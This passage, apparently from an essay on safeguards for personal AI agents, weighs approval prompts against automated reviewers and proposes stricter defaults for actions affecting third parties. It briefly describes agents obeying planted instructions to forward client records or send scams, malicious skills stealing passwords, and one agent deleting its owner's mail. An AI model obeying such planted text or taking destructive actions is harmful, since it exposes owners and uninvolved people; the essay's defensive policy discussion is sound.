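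The backfire argument counts against frequent prompts more than against protection in general. An automated reviewer, a scan of new plugins or a short delay before sending an email can limit damage without training people to click "yes". The argument would be much stronger if many users also switched those off. At Gusto, the automated reviewer seems to have had the opposite effect.

The more serious problem is that an agent often puts other people at risk as well as its owner. A mailbox contains other people's letters, medical news and addresses, and those people haven't agreed to give an agent access to them. An agent that follows a planted instruction can forward a client's records or send a convincing scam to everyone in the address book. A malicious skill that steals a work password exposes the employer. When Yue's agent deleted mail, the loss was mostly Yue's, as far as anyone has reported,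 but the agent could as easily have used the same access to send mail to strangers.

Holding people responsible after a leak works less well for agents than for email. An agent's leak may leave no obvious trace, its owner may not know it happened, and a private individual may be unable to pay for the damage. A defender of user choice could reply that we already trust people with other people's secrets, since anyone can forward a private email and we hold them responsible afterward instead of locking their mail program. That works reasonably well when the victim can find out who did it.

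Given this distinction, defaults could be strict for some actions and relaxed for others. An agent could edit its owner's files freely, particularly where the owner can undo the changes. By default, it would have to pass some check before messaging other people, making payments, or sharing or deleting records that belong to others, and an owner who loosened that check would take on responsibility for the results. These categories aren't always easy to separate, since a shell command can do any of these things and the owner's files may include a client's contract. But most of the remaining interruptions would come when someone other than the owner could lose something.
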